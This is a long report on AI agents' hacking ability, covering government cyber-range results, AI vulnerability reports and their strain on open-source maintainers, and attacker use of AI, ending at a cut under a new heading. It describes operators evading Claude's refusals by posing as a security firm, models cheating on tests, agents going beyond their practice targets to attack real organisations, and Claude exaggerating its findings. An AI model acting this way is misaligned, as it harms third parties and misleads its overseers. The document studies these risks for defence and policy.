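AISI's range *The Last Ones* simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI has deliberately placed weaknesses along the way.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and later reported 3 of 10.

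The other range, *Cooling Tower*, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a new version of the same model can change the results without a new release.

With only ten attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with one from 26 to 88 per cent. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck, though success on a range where the earlier version had failed makes a real improvement more likely.

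*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two ranges and found that each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. AISI stopped runs at 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and many attackers could afford more than that.

Cheaper models are reaching similar results months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The best of them in July, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. On single tasks, the gap was four months. A full run of The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46.

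### How reliable each step has to be

Finishing even 3 attempts in 10 requires a high success rate at each step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a single failure ended the run, an agent that succeeded at each step with probability *p* would finish with probability *p*³². A 30 per cent chance of finishing would require a *p* of about 96.3 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance would require about 98.4 per cent.

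| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average failed steps if a person repaired each one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 3.2 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99.5% | 85% | 0.2 |

Raising the agent's success rate at each step by two percentage points doubles its finishing rate because it cuts failures by more than half, from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent of steps. An expert would have had to step in to rescue the agent about once per run at the 3.7 per cent failure rate, and about once every two runs at 1.6 per cent.

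If runs are cheap, an attacker may not need the expert. Five independent runs, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and at 60 per cent each the chance rises to 99 per cent. A failed run in a test range only uses up tokens, but in a real network it might alert somebody and spoil the remaining attempts.

Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. A password found early may make several later steps easy, while a wrong belief about the network may make them fail. An agent can also retry a step until its budget runs out. Some steps need certain knowledge, and a model that lacks it gets stuck there on every run. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

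AISI's April results allow a rough check of whether every step is equally likely to succeed. If each had a 96.3 per cent chance, the failed runs should have stopped after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of them complete, so its seven failed runs averaged nearly 18. Seven runs are too few to be sure, but the model seems to have been more reliable than 96.3 per cent on the early steps and then failed at a few hard ones. If so, a new version could double its completion rate just by learning to pass one of those hard steps.

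### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It then spent five months building *Zero Energy*, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network's machines have automatic protection, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find.

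The agents received one objective, administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network, and no further help. AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
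| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. A perfect score over 12 runs means the true success rate is very likely above 74 per cent. Both Astra models also tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in that headline was the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median.

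The range was still easier than AISI intended because a mistake in the network set-up let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking in. They had no passwords for these systems, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network, an advantage that AISI had given deliberately in The Last Ones. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

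AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work in the simulation, and the machines had only the updates available before September. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real employees. Without these, an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search through.

OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI says that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating, and in particular shows that the models can carry out such an attack from a high-level goal.

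KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC does think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports that caution. On the company's CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. So although it broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, it still fails against many other targets. It also did better on hard challenges than on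 medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what will stop an agent.

### Ranges with active defenders

Zero Energy had no security team to watch the network, cut off suspicious machines or change stolen passwords, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but its published results do not yet include one.

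The machines in *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of ranges published in June, have their own defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that some agents altered their attacks to get past them, and that the agents completed a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks.

The best evidence on defenders that respond comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), a paper in which AI agents attacked and defended the same networks. Without a defender, the attackers' success was between 41 and 100 per cent, depending on the range. In a military scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender fully contained the attack after 48 minutes, and the attacker compromised none of the 15 machines. In a company scenario, the defender did not stop the attack, but the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45 per cent fewer machines.

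An active defender can make a large difference, at least against the models of last spring. No comparable published test uses the Astra models on either side, and both attack and defence have probably improved since. The defender in the test was software that could act within minutes, whereas a human team might take hours to notice an alert at night. That could be fast enough to stop a run that takes 15 hours, but may not be for one that takes five. The NCSC expects that defenders could detect attacks like those on Zero Energy, but someone would still have to act on the alerts.

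### Safeguards and shortcuts

The testers switched off the models' safeguards for both ExploitGym's main results and Zero Energy. This makes sense for measuring ability, since refusals would hide it, but it means the scores overstate what someone with an ordinary account could get. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. A refusal rate for single requests is hard to convert into a chance of completing a whole attack, because an attack needs many forbidden steps and a patient attacker can keep rephrasing.

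Models can also raise their scores by cheating. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this, and all five tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. To account for this, ExploitGym has another AI agent review each success. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text on 226 tasks, but only 157 counted because it had not used the intended flaw on the other 69. A criminal wouldn't care which flaw the agent used, but an agent that takes whatever route works is harder for an authorised tester to keep within scope.

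The rules of a test also have to hold outside the sandbox. In the incident AISI reported in August, agents with internet access acted against real people during a range test. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, the agents had no internet access.

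## Defensive use: human validation, disclosure and repair

A flaw that an agent finds helps defenders only after somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Finding flaws has become much easier. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By October the company's models had produced more than 29,000 suspected flaws in open-source projects, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Checking, reporting and repair still depend on people, and the speed of their work now limits how quickly flaws are fixed.

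### Firefox, from the first crash to the repair

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's work with Mozilla in early 2026 began as a test of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers first asked the model to find published flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found a high share of them, but some may have been in its training data. The researchers then gave it the current version, starting with the JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code.

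After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error in Firefox. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest version, and two colleagues also confirmed it. They sent Mozilla a report with a fix that the model had written and they had checked. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic while its staff were still sorting through those crashes. Anthropic shared a few more flaws that its staff had confirmed by hand, and Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. This moved much of the checking from Anthropic to Mozilla, which worked partly because the reports were easy to check. Mozilla's team said three things made them trustworthy: a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a proposed repair.

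Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, but Mozilla recognised only 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equalled almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla repaired in 2025. Mozilla wrote its own repairs and shipped most of them in Firefox 148.

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). An organisation with its own security engineers can evidently handle many findings, but most open-source projects have no such staff.

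### How far experts agreed with the model

If the model's reports are reliable enough, people may not need to check every one. The evidence for this in April came from 198 Mythos Preview reports that contracted experts had reviewed. According to Carlini and colleagues, the experts agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of the reports and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. The scale has four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and the model's rating was off by two or more levels in about four reports.

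Agreement this close supports checking a sample of reports instead of all of them. If reviewers picked 60 reports at random from a large batch and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one report in 20 was wrong. They could then send the rest unchecked.

However, Anthropic sent the experts its most severe findings first, so the 198 reports were not a random sample. The results also got worse as the review continued. By 22 May, outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic's own staff had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws but only 62.4 per cent to be high or critical, which means they lowered the rating of 493 real flaws. Either the first 198 were unusually clear cases or the model did worse as the search widened.

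In Garrity's comparison, maintainers gave even lower severity ratings, marking about half of the findings high or critical, whereas Claude had marked nine in ten that way. They know how people use their software and which parts an attacker could realistically reach. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the maintainer's rating generally prevails when the two sides disagree.

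Sampling is riskier for flaws that no crash detector can confirm. A tool can establish that a memory error is real, which leaves the expert mostly to judge how serious it is. Confirming a logic flaw requires knowing what the designers intended. For example, a web page that shows one customer's invoices to another user could be a serious leak, or a feature intended for accountants. Anthropic's search concentrated on memory errors, so the 89 per cent agreement is weak evidence of how well the model would judge logic flaws.

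### Ninety days, plus forty-five

In April, Anthropic followed coordinated-disclosure rules that gave a software maker 90 days from receiving a report to release a repair. Anthropic then waited about 45 days after the repair before publishing the technical details, so that users had time to install it. The longest normal wait between report and publication was about 135 days. The deadline gives the finder some leverage, since a maker who expected the flaw to stay secret could leave it unrepaired.

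By 7 April, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of Mythos Preview's findings, mostly because findings were still waiting to be checked and most maintainers had not yet received any. The model had been searching for only a few weeks. Anthropic ranked every finding, sent the most severe ones to contractors and told maintainers about a flaw only after a contractor had confirmed it. Even by 22 May, Anthropic had reported only about 1,600 of some 23,000 suspected flaws.

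### What maintainers had repaired by November

The next counts show whether repairs caught up once the reports went out. Anthropic published the first figures on its dashboard on 22 May, alongside an update on Project Glasswing, and Anthropic gave the latest on 2 November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
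| Of these, sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

The first row is only roughly comparable, because the May figure covers Mythos Preview alone and the November figure covers other Claude models too.

Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of repairs by about three. The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The number still unrepaired is probably somewhat lower, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic may not notice.

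In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also said there was something "fishy" about the data that he did not understand, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release the details. In May, the low number of repairs had a reasonable explanation, because most of the 90-day periods had not yet ended. Maintainers had by then repaired 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them.

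By November, timing alone could not explain why so many flaws remained unrepaired. Even if all 629 repairs had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of the flaws reported by that date would still have been unrepaired more than two months after the deadline. The percentage is approximate because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. On 16 November the company acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being repaired or published. It gave their maintainers another 30 days (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

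Some of the delay came before maintainers learned of the flaws. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2 per cent of them valid, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Many others were real flaws that Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report. The 94.2 per cent figure overstates how many findings are useful, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

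A separate effort by the security company Trail of Bits has a better record. The company's *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted repairs for 466, or 23 per cent, and another 213 repairs are awaiting a decision. The company submits many of the repairs itself, which probably helps, although the two efforts cover different projects.

Companies that repair their own code move much faster. In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Other companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much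 of the difference to these companies owning their code, which meant they did not have to send a report to a volunteer and wait.

### The load on maintainers

Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, has described this wait from the volunteer's side. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), divide the flood of AI reports into two periods. In the first, the reports were politely and confidently worded but false. One described a crash that had never happened in a function that did not exist. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026 because its maintainers were exhausted from explaining that such flaws weren't real.

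The reports then improved in quality but kept coming in large numbers. Stenberg says that each one takes hours or days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Once a maintainer has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, which is consistent with quick repairs if much of that time goes on waiting and assessment. Duplicates add to the work, since several people may run the same tool on the same code. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

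Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 reports arrive and each takes four hours to assess. That is 12,000 hours of work, or between six and seven years for one full-time employee working roughly 1,750 to 2,000 hours a year. Ten people would need seven or eight months, during which the agents could produce thousands more reports. A bigger budget can double the number of agents, but reviewers are harder to add because they have to understand the code.

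Stenberg quotes a case from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce each finding and $36 to review it, not counting repairs.

Maintainers also still receive false reports. A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI submissions affect large projects most, and that maintainers of those projects named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

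Accurate reports can also be a poor use of a maintainer's time. Curl recently joined OSS Scanner, a service that uses Anthropic's models to scan open-source projects and sends the findings directly to maintainers. Of its first 45 findings, 41 identified a problem, but in *curl on OSS-Scanner* Stenberg calls their severity "trivial" and says most involved situations no user had ever run into. Eleven were still unaddressed when he wrote, and he suggests that curl might reconsider taking part.

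Maintainers can't ignore the queue, though, because some of the reports are urgent. In October, one report revealed a flaw serious enough for curl's maintainers to bring the next release forward by a few weeks (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The release also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities.

One response is to filter findings more before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Another response is to share the work. In June the Linux Foundation and about 20 members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects.

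### An AI system and a fuzzer on the same code

Defenders with limited time also have to decide which tools to spend it on. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in widely used software, compared an AI system with a conventional one in October (Groß, 2026, *Fuzzers vs. AI*). Google runs both on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code once a day. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously.

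| April to September 2026 | BigSleep (AI) | Fuzzilli (fuzzer) |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a repair | 45 | 37 |

Neither tool leads in every row. BigSleep sent more reports, but many concerned faulty settings with little effect on security. Fuzzilli appeared to find more vulnerabilities, but Groß then removed duplicates, reports of intended behavior and reports that never led to a repair. That left BigSleep slightly ahead on the last and most useful count. Nearly half of its vulnerability reports led to a repair, compared with about a fifth of Fuzzilli's.

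The flaws found by BigSleep and Fuzzilli overlapped by only 25 per cent. If that is a share of all the distinct flaws, the two tools found about 66. A team using only BigSleep would have missed around 21 of them, and one using only Fuzzilli around 29. Groß notes that this method tends to underestimate the overlap, probably because once one tool's report leads to a repair, the other can no longer find the flaw. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60 per cent.

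At either figure, relying on one tool would leave many flaws for someone else to find. Groß recommends using both. He does not say which is cheaper per flaw, because Google has not tuned either system for cost. The comparison covers only one program, for which Google had a mature, specialised fuzzer. A project without such a fuzzer might get relatively more from the AI system.

### Whether people should check less

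In April Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human review, and they promised to announce any change in advance. By May Anthropic had already relaxed it in part, sending 1,129 unchecked reports, some at maintainers' request. By November about 63 per cent of all its reports had gone out without an independent check. OSS Scanner, launched in October, provides unchecked reports as a regular service to projects that sign up.

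Human review catches inflated severity ratings, duplicate reports, and repairs that hide a crash without fixing its cause, so maintainers don't have to find these errors themselves. It also protects the finder's reputation, since a maintainer who has read several false reports from the same finder may not read the next one carefully.

But it would be hard to justify checking every report only to remove the false ones. In the illustration above, if 5.8 per cent of the 3,000 reports were false, as in the outside firms' reviews, checking them all would take 12,000 hours and spare maintainers 174 false reports, or about 700 hours of work. This comparison slightly understates the value of review, because a well-written report also makes the real flaws quicker to handle, and reviewers are paid while many maintainers are not.

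Human validation also delays reports. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had found those flaws first. An attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it before the review is finished, and Anthropic says that independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve.

Anthropic and Project Zero have responded by shortening their deadlines. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, and will wait 30 days after a repair before publishing full details. It can extend the deadline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

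Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will cut this limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It has dropped the extra 30 days it gave users to install a repair, since attackers can now work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately. It will publish on schedule whether or not the maker has repaired the flaw. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. Staff will still track repairs, but their judgement will no longer affect the publication date.

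The two policies treat severity differently. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws, which makes sense if the aim is to limit damage. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so every flaw gets the same deadline under the other policy. Anthropic's rule requires someone to judge severity correctly, and Claude and the maintainers often disagree about how severe a flaw is.

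Software makers warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline all at once would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers. Makers might also rush to fix the flaws with deadlines and neglect worse ones without them, and some might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. These objections persuaded Project Zero to phase in the change, and they apply more strongly to volunteers than to large companies.

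The case for less human review is strongest when a project's maintainers have asked for raw findings, can confirm them with a crash detector and have time to repair them. Mozilla met all three conditions. For logic flaws, or for a project that two people run in their spare time, an expert's check still saves the maintainers work they may not have time to do. Anthropic's new 30- and 45-day deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, so maintainers do not have to rush to deal with unconfirmed reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service offers little to the projects with the longest backlogs, which need more people to write and test repairs.

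## Use by attackers

Attackers don't have to wait for flaws to be repaired, and they don't publish their failures. Most of what the public knows about their use of AI agents comes from AI developers who can read requests sent to their models and from investigators who find what attackers leave behind. In the best-documented case, from 2025, people still approved the important steps. By autumn 2026, at least one attacker had a system that built and launched exploits without human approval.

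### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding tool. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes this to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was trying to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

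The operators chose the targets and built the harness that directed the model. Claude then did most of the remaining work, which included exploring networks, finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but a model usually has no way to check who has authorised a job. To avoid a refusal, the operators pretended to be a legitimate security company testing defences.

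Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself, and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic doesn't count these decisions in the full report, but in a shorter announcement with the same title it estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

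Human review was brief in two examples from the full report. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, the model spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the review. The person's share of the time was about 3 to 5 per cent in both, so much of the human effort probably went into choosing targets and setting up the system. The approvals did little to limit the size of the campaign, since someone who spends ten minutes on each four-hour intrusion could in theory supervise 24 at once.

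### How reliable Anthropic's estimates are

Security researchers questioned the report when it came out, partly because outsiders could check so little of it. It names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some people outside the company may have been able to check parts of the report.

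The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. It could see only what the attackers did through Claude, not any work they did by hand or with other models, so the true human share may be higher. The attackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams after the first intrusions, and Anthropic could not see everything those teams did. The shorter announcement broadens the claim by applying the percentage to the whole campaign instead of the tactical work.

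That announcement first said that the model had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing instructions, so the evidence that the model worked unattended for long stretches is fairly good, though the exact percentage is less reliable.

There are also reasons to doubt how impressive the attack was. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and most of its targets seem to have kept it out. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a later analysis, Anthropic wrote that the campaign used about as many techniques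 as medium-risk attackers do, and that it stood out because an AI agent orchestrated them.

### Google finds exploits launched without approval

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented this. By September, Google had described agents that took over a cloud resource and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours, according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*. But Google also said that month that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

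On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence was a framework called exploit_agent, which investigators had found on an attacker's exposed server. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework monitored popular web software for patches, identified what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved in that workflow. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

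Google's evidence supports a narrower claim than some headlines make. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, begins by describing an attack that AI ran from end to end. But he quotes Google as saying only that attackers had fully automated finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that the company's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is still involved.

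The server held scripts for some of the work that follows a break-in, such as exploring a victim's network from the inside, but a person could have run them by hand. The stolen data shows that the attackers had got into somebody's systems, possibly without exploit_agent. According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google did not disclose how many organisations the framework had breached and acknowledged that some AI-made exploits didn't work.

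The published accounts also give no measured time between a repair and exploit_agent's first working exploit. The nearest evidence from real attacks concerns PaperCut's print-management software. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in the software within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who are also thought to have used language models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations.

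In October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days for two newly repaired flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Otto says most didn't work and AI had probably written them. He also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of these flaws AI had found.

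Google found exploit_agent because its owner had left a server exposed, so it is hard to guess how common such systems are. A more careful attacker might have a similar one that nobody has noticed. For now, these frameworks leave many traces in their victims' records, which makes them easier to detect. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, and *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's own AI defences alongside its warning.

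### The decisions that people kept

In an operation that Anthropic had identified in June 2025, people were still directing the work as it went along. By that September, the espionage group only approved certain steps. With exploit_agent, at least one of those approvals had disappeared:

| Decision | Espionage campaign, 2025 | exploit_agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People chose them | A person set up the system, but it is unclear who or what picked each victim |
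| Launching an exploit | A person approved it | Automatic |
| Moving from access to theft | A person approved it | Not known |
| Using the stolen data | People decided what to keep, and other teams probably took over the access | Not known |

Better models probably contributed to the change, but the two groups also had different jobs. A spy who wants particular documents from a government agency has good reason to look before acting, because a clumsy attempt may alert the agency and ruin months of work. Someone attacking large numbers of websites through a known flaw loses very little when one attempt fails.

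Launching the exploit also replaces some of the checking that people did in 2025. If the model is wrong about a flaw, the exploit fails and the system can try another website without anyone having to read a report first. A false claim about the value of a stolen document is much harder to catch automatically, so exploit_agent is weak evidence that a campaign like the one in 2025 could now run without any approvals.

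According to Riley, Google expects attackers to find it more efficient to use language models on N-days than to search for zero-days, because there is only a limited amount of material to study once a fix is public.

### Who can still stop a hostile operator

An authorised tester's pause for approval protects the system's owner, but an attacker pauses to protect the operation and will stop doing so once the reviews take more time than they save. No law or product setting can make a criminal have a person review the agent's actions. The checks that protect victims therefore have to come from others, mainly the model's provider, the software's maker and the organisation that installs the repair.

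A provider that runs the model on its own computers handles every request, so it can refuse one, notice a pattern across several or close the account. Anthropic caught the espionage group this way, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Vetted access and cyber classifiers are meant to catch such users earlier.

Checking customers' identities helps little when an attacker has stolen an honest company's password. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it. Others broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems there at the owners' expense. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million in total.

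The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot oversee how attackers use it. Their requests never reach the developer, so it has nothing to monitor and no accounts to close. Attackers can also retrain their copies to refuse less often. The developer's last point of control is the decision to publish the model, because it cannot recall copies afterwards.

exploit_agent used both leading commercial models and models that ran on machines the attackers chose, so closing its commercial accounts might have slowed it down without stopping it. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports that in its own tests, an open-weight model produced working exploits from public notices and patches alone, often for flaws that had no published exploit. AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap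 holds, a provider that controls access to a new model gives defenders some months to prepare before attackers can run something similar themselves.

The open-source frameworks that attackers use as harnesses are hard to control because penetration testers also use them and anyone can download them without approval. Otto reports that attackers have used such frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and to scan organisations across Asia.

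The other two checkpoints work whichever model the attacker has. The software's maker decides when to publish a fix, which attackers can then study. Each organisation that uses the software then decides when to install the fix. Matthews reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

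If an attacker has a working exploit one day after a repair comes out, and an organisation installs the repair after 30 days, the organisation is exposed for 29 days. A provider's safeguards that made the attacker take twice as long would reduce the exposure to 28 days, while installing the repair in half the time would reduce it to 14. Hultquist wants defenders to keep up by using AI agents, which Google sells, but installing repairs sooner reduces exposure whichever products an organisation uses.

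Installing patches faster can't help against a zero-day, because there is no patch to install. Attackers were already exploiting the PaperCut flaws in late August, before the flaws became public. An organisation attacked this way has to notice the intruder and cut off the affected machines, and it may have very little time. In the campaign that followed the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise found that one intruder became administrator of the victim's network within minutes of first getting in.

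## Test runs that reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran to measure how well the agents could hack. No criminal or spy directed the attacks. The testers had given the agents practice targets, but the agents went beyond them while trying to complete their tasks. The testers found out days or months later.

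### OpenAI and Hugging Face

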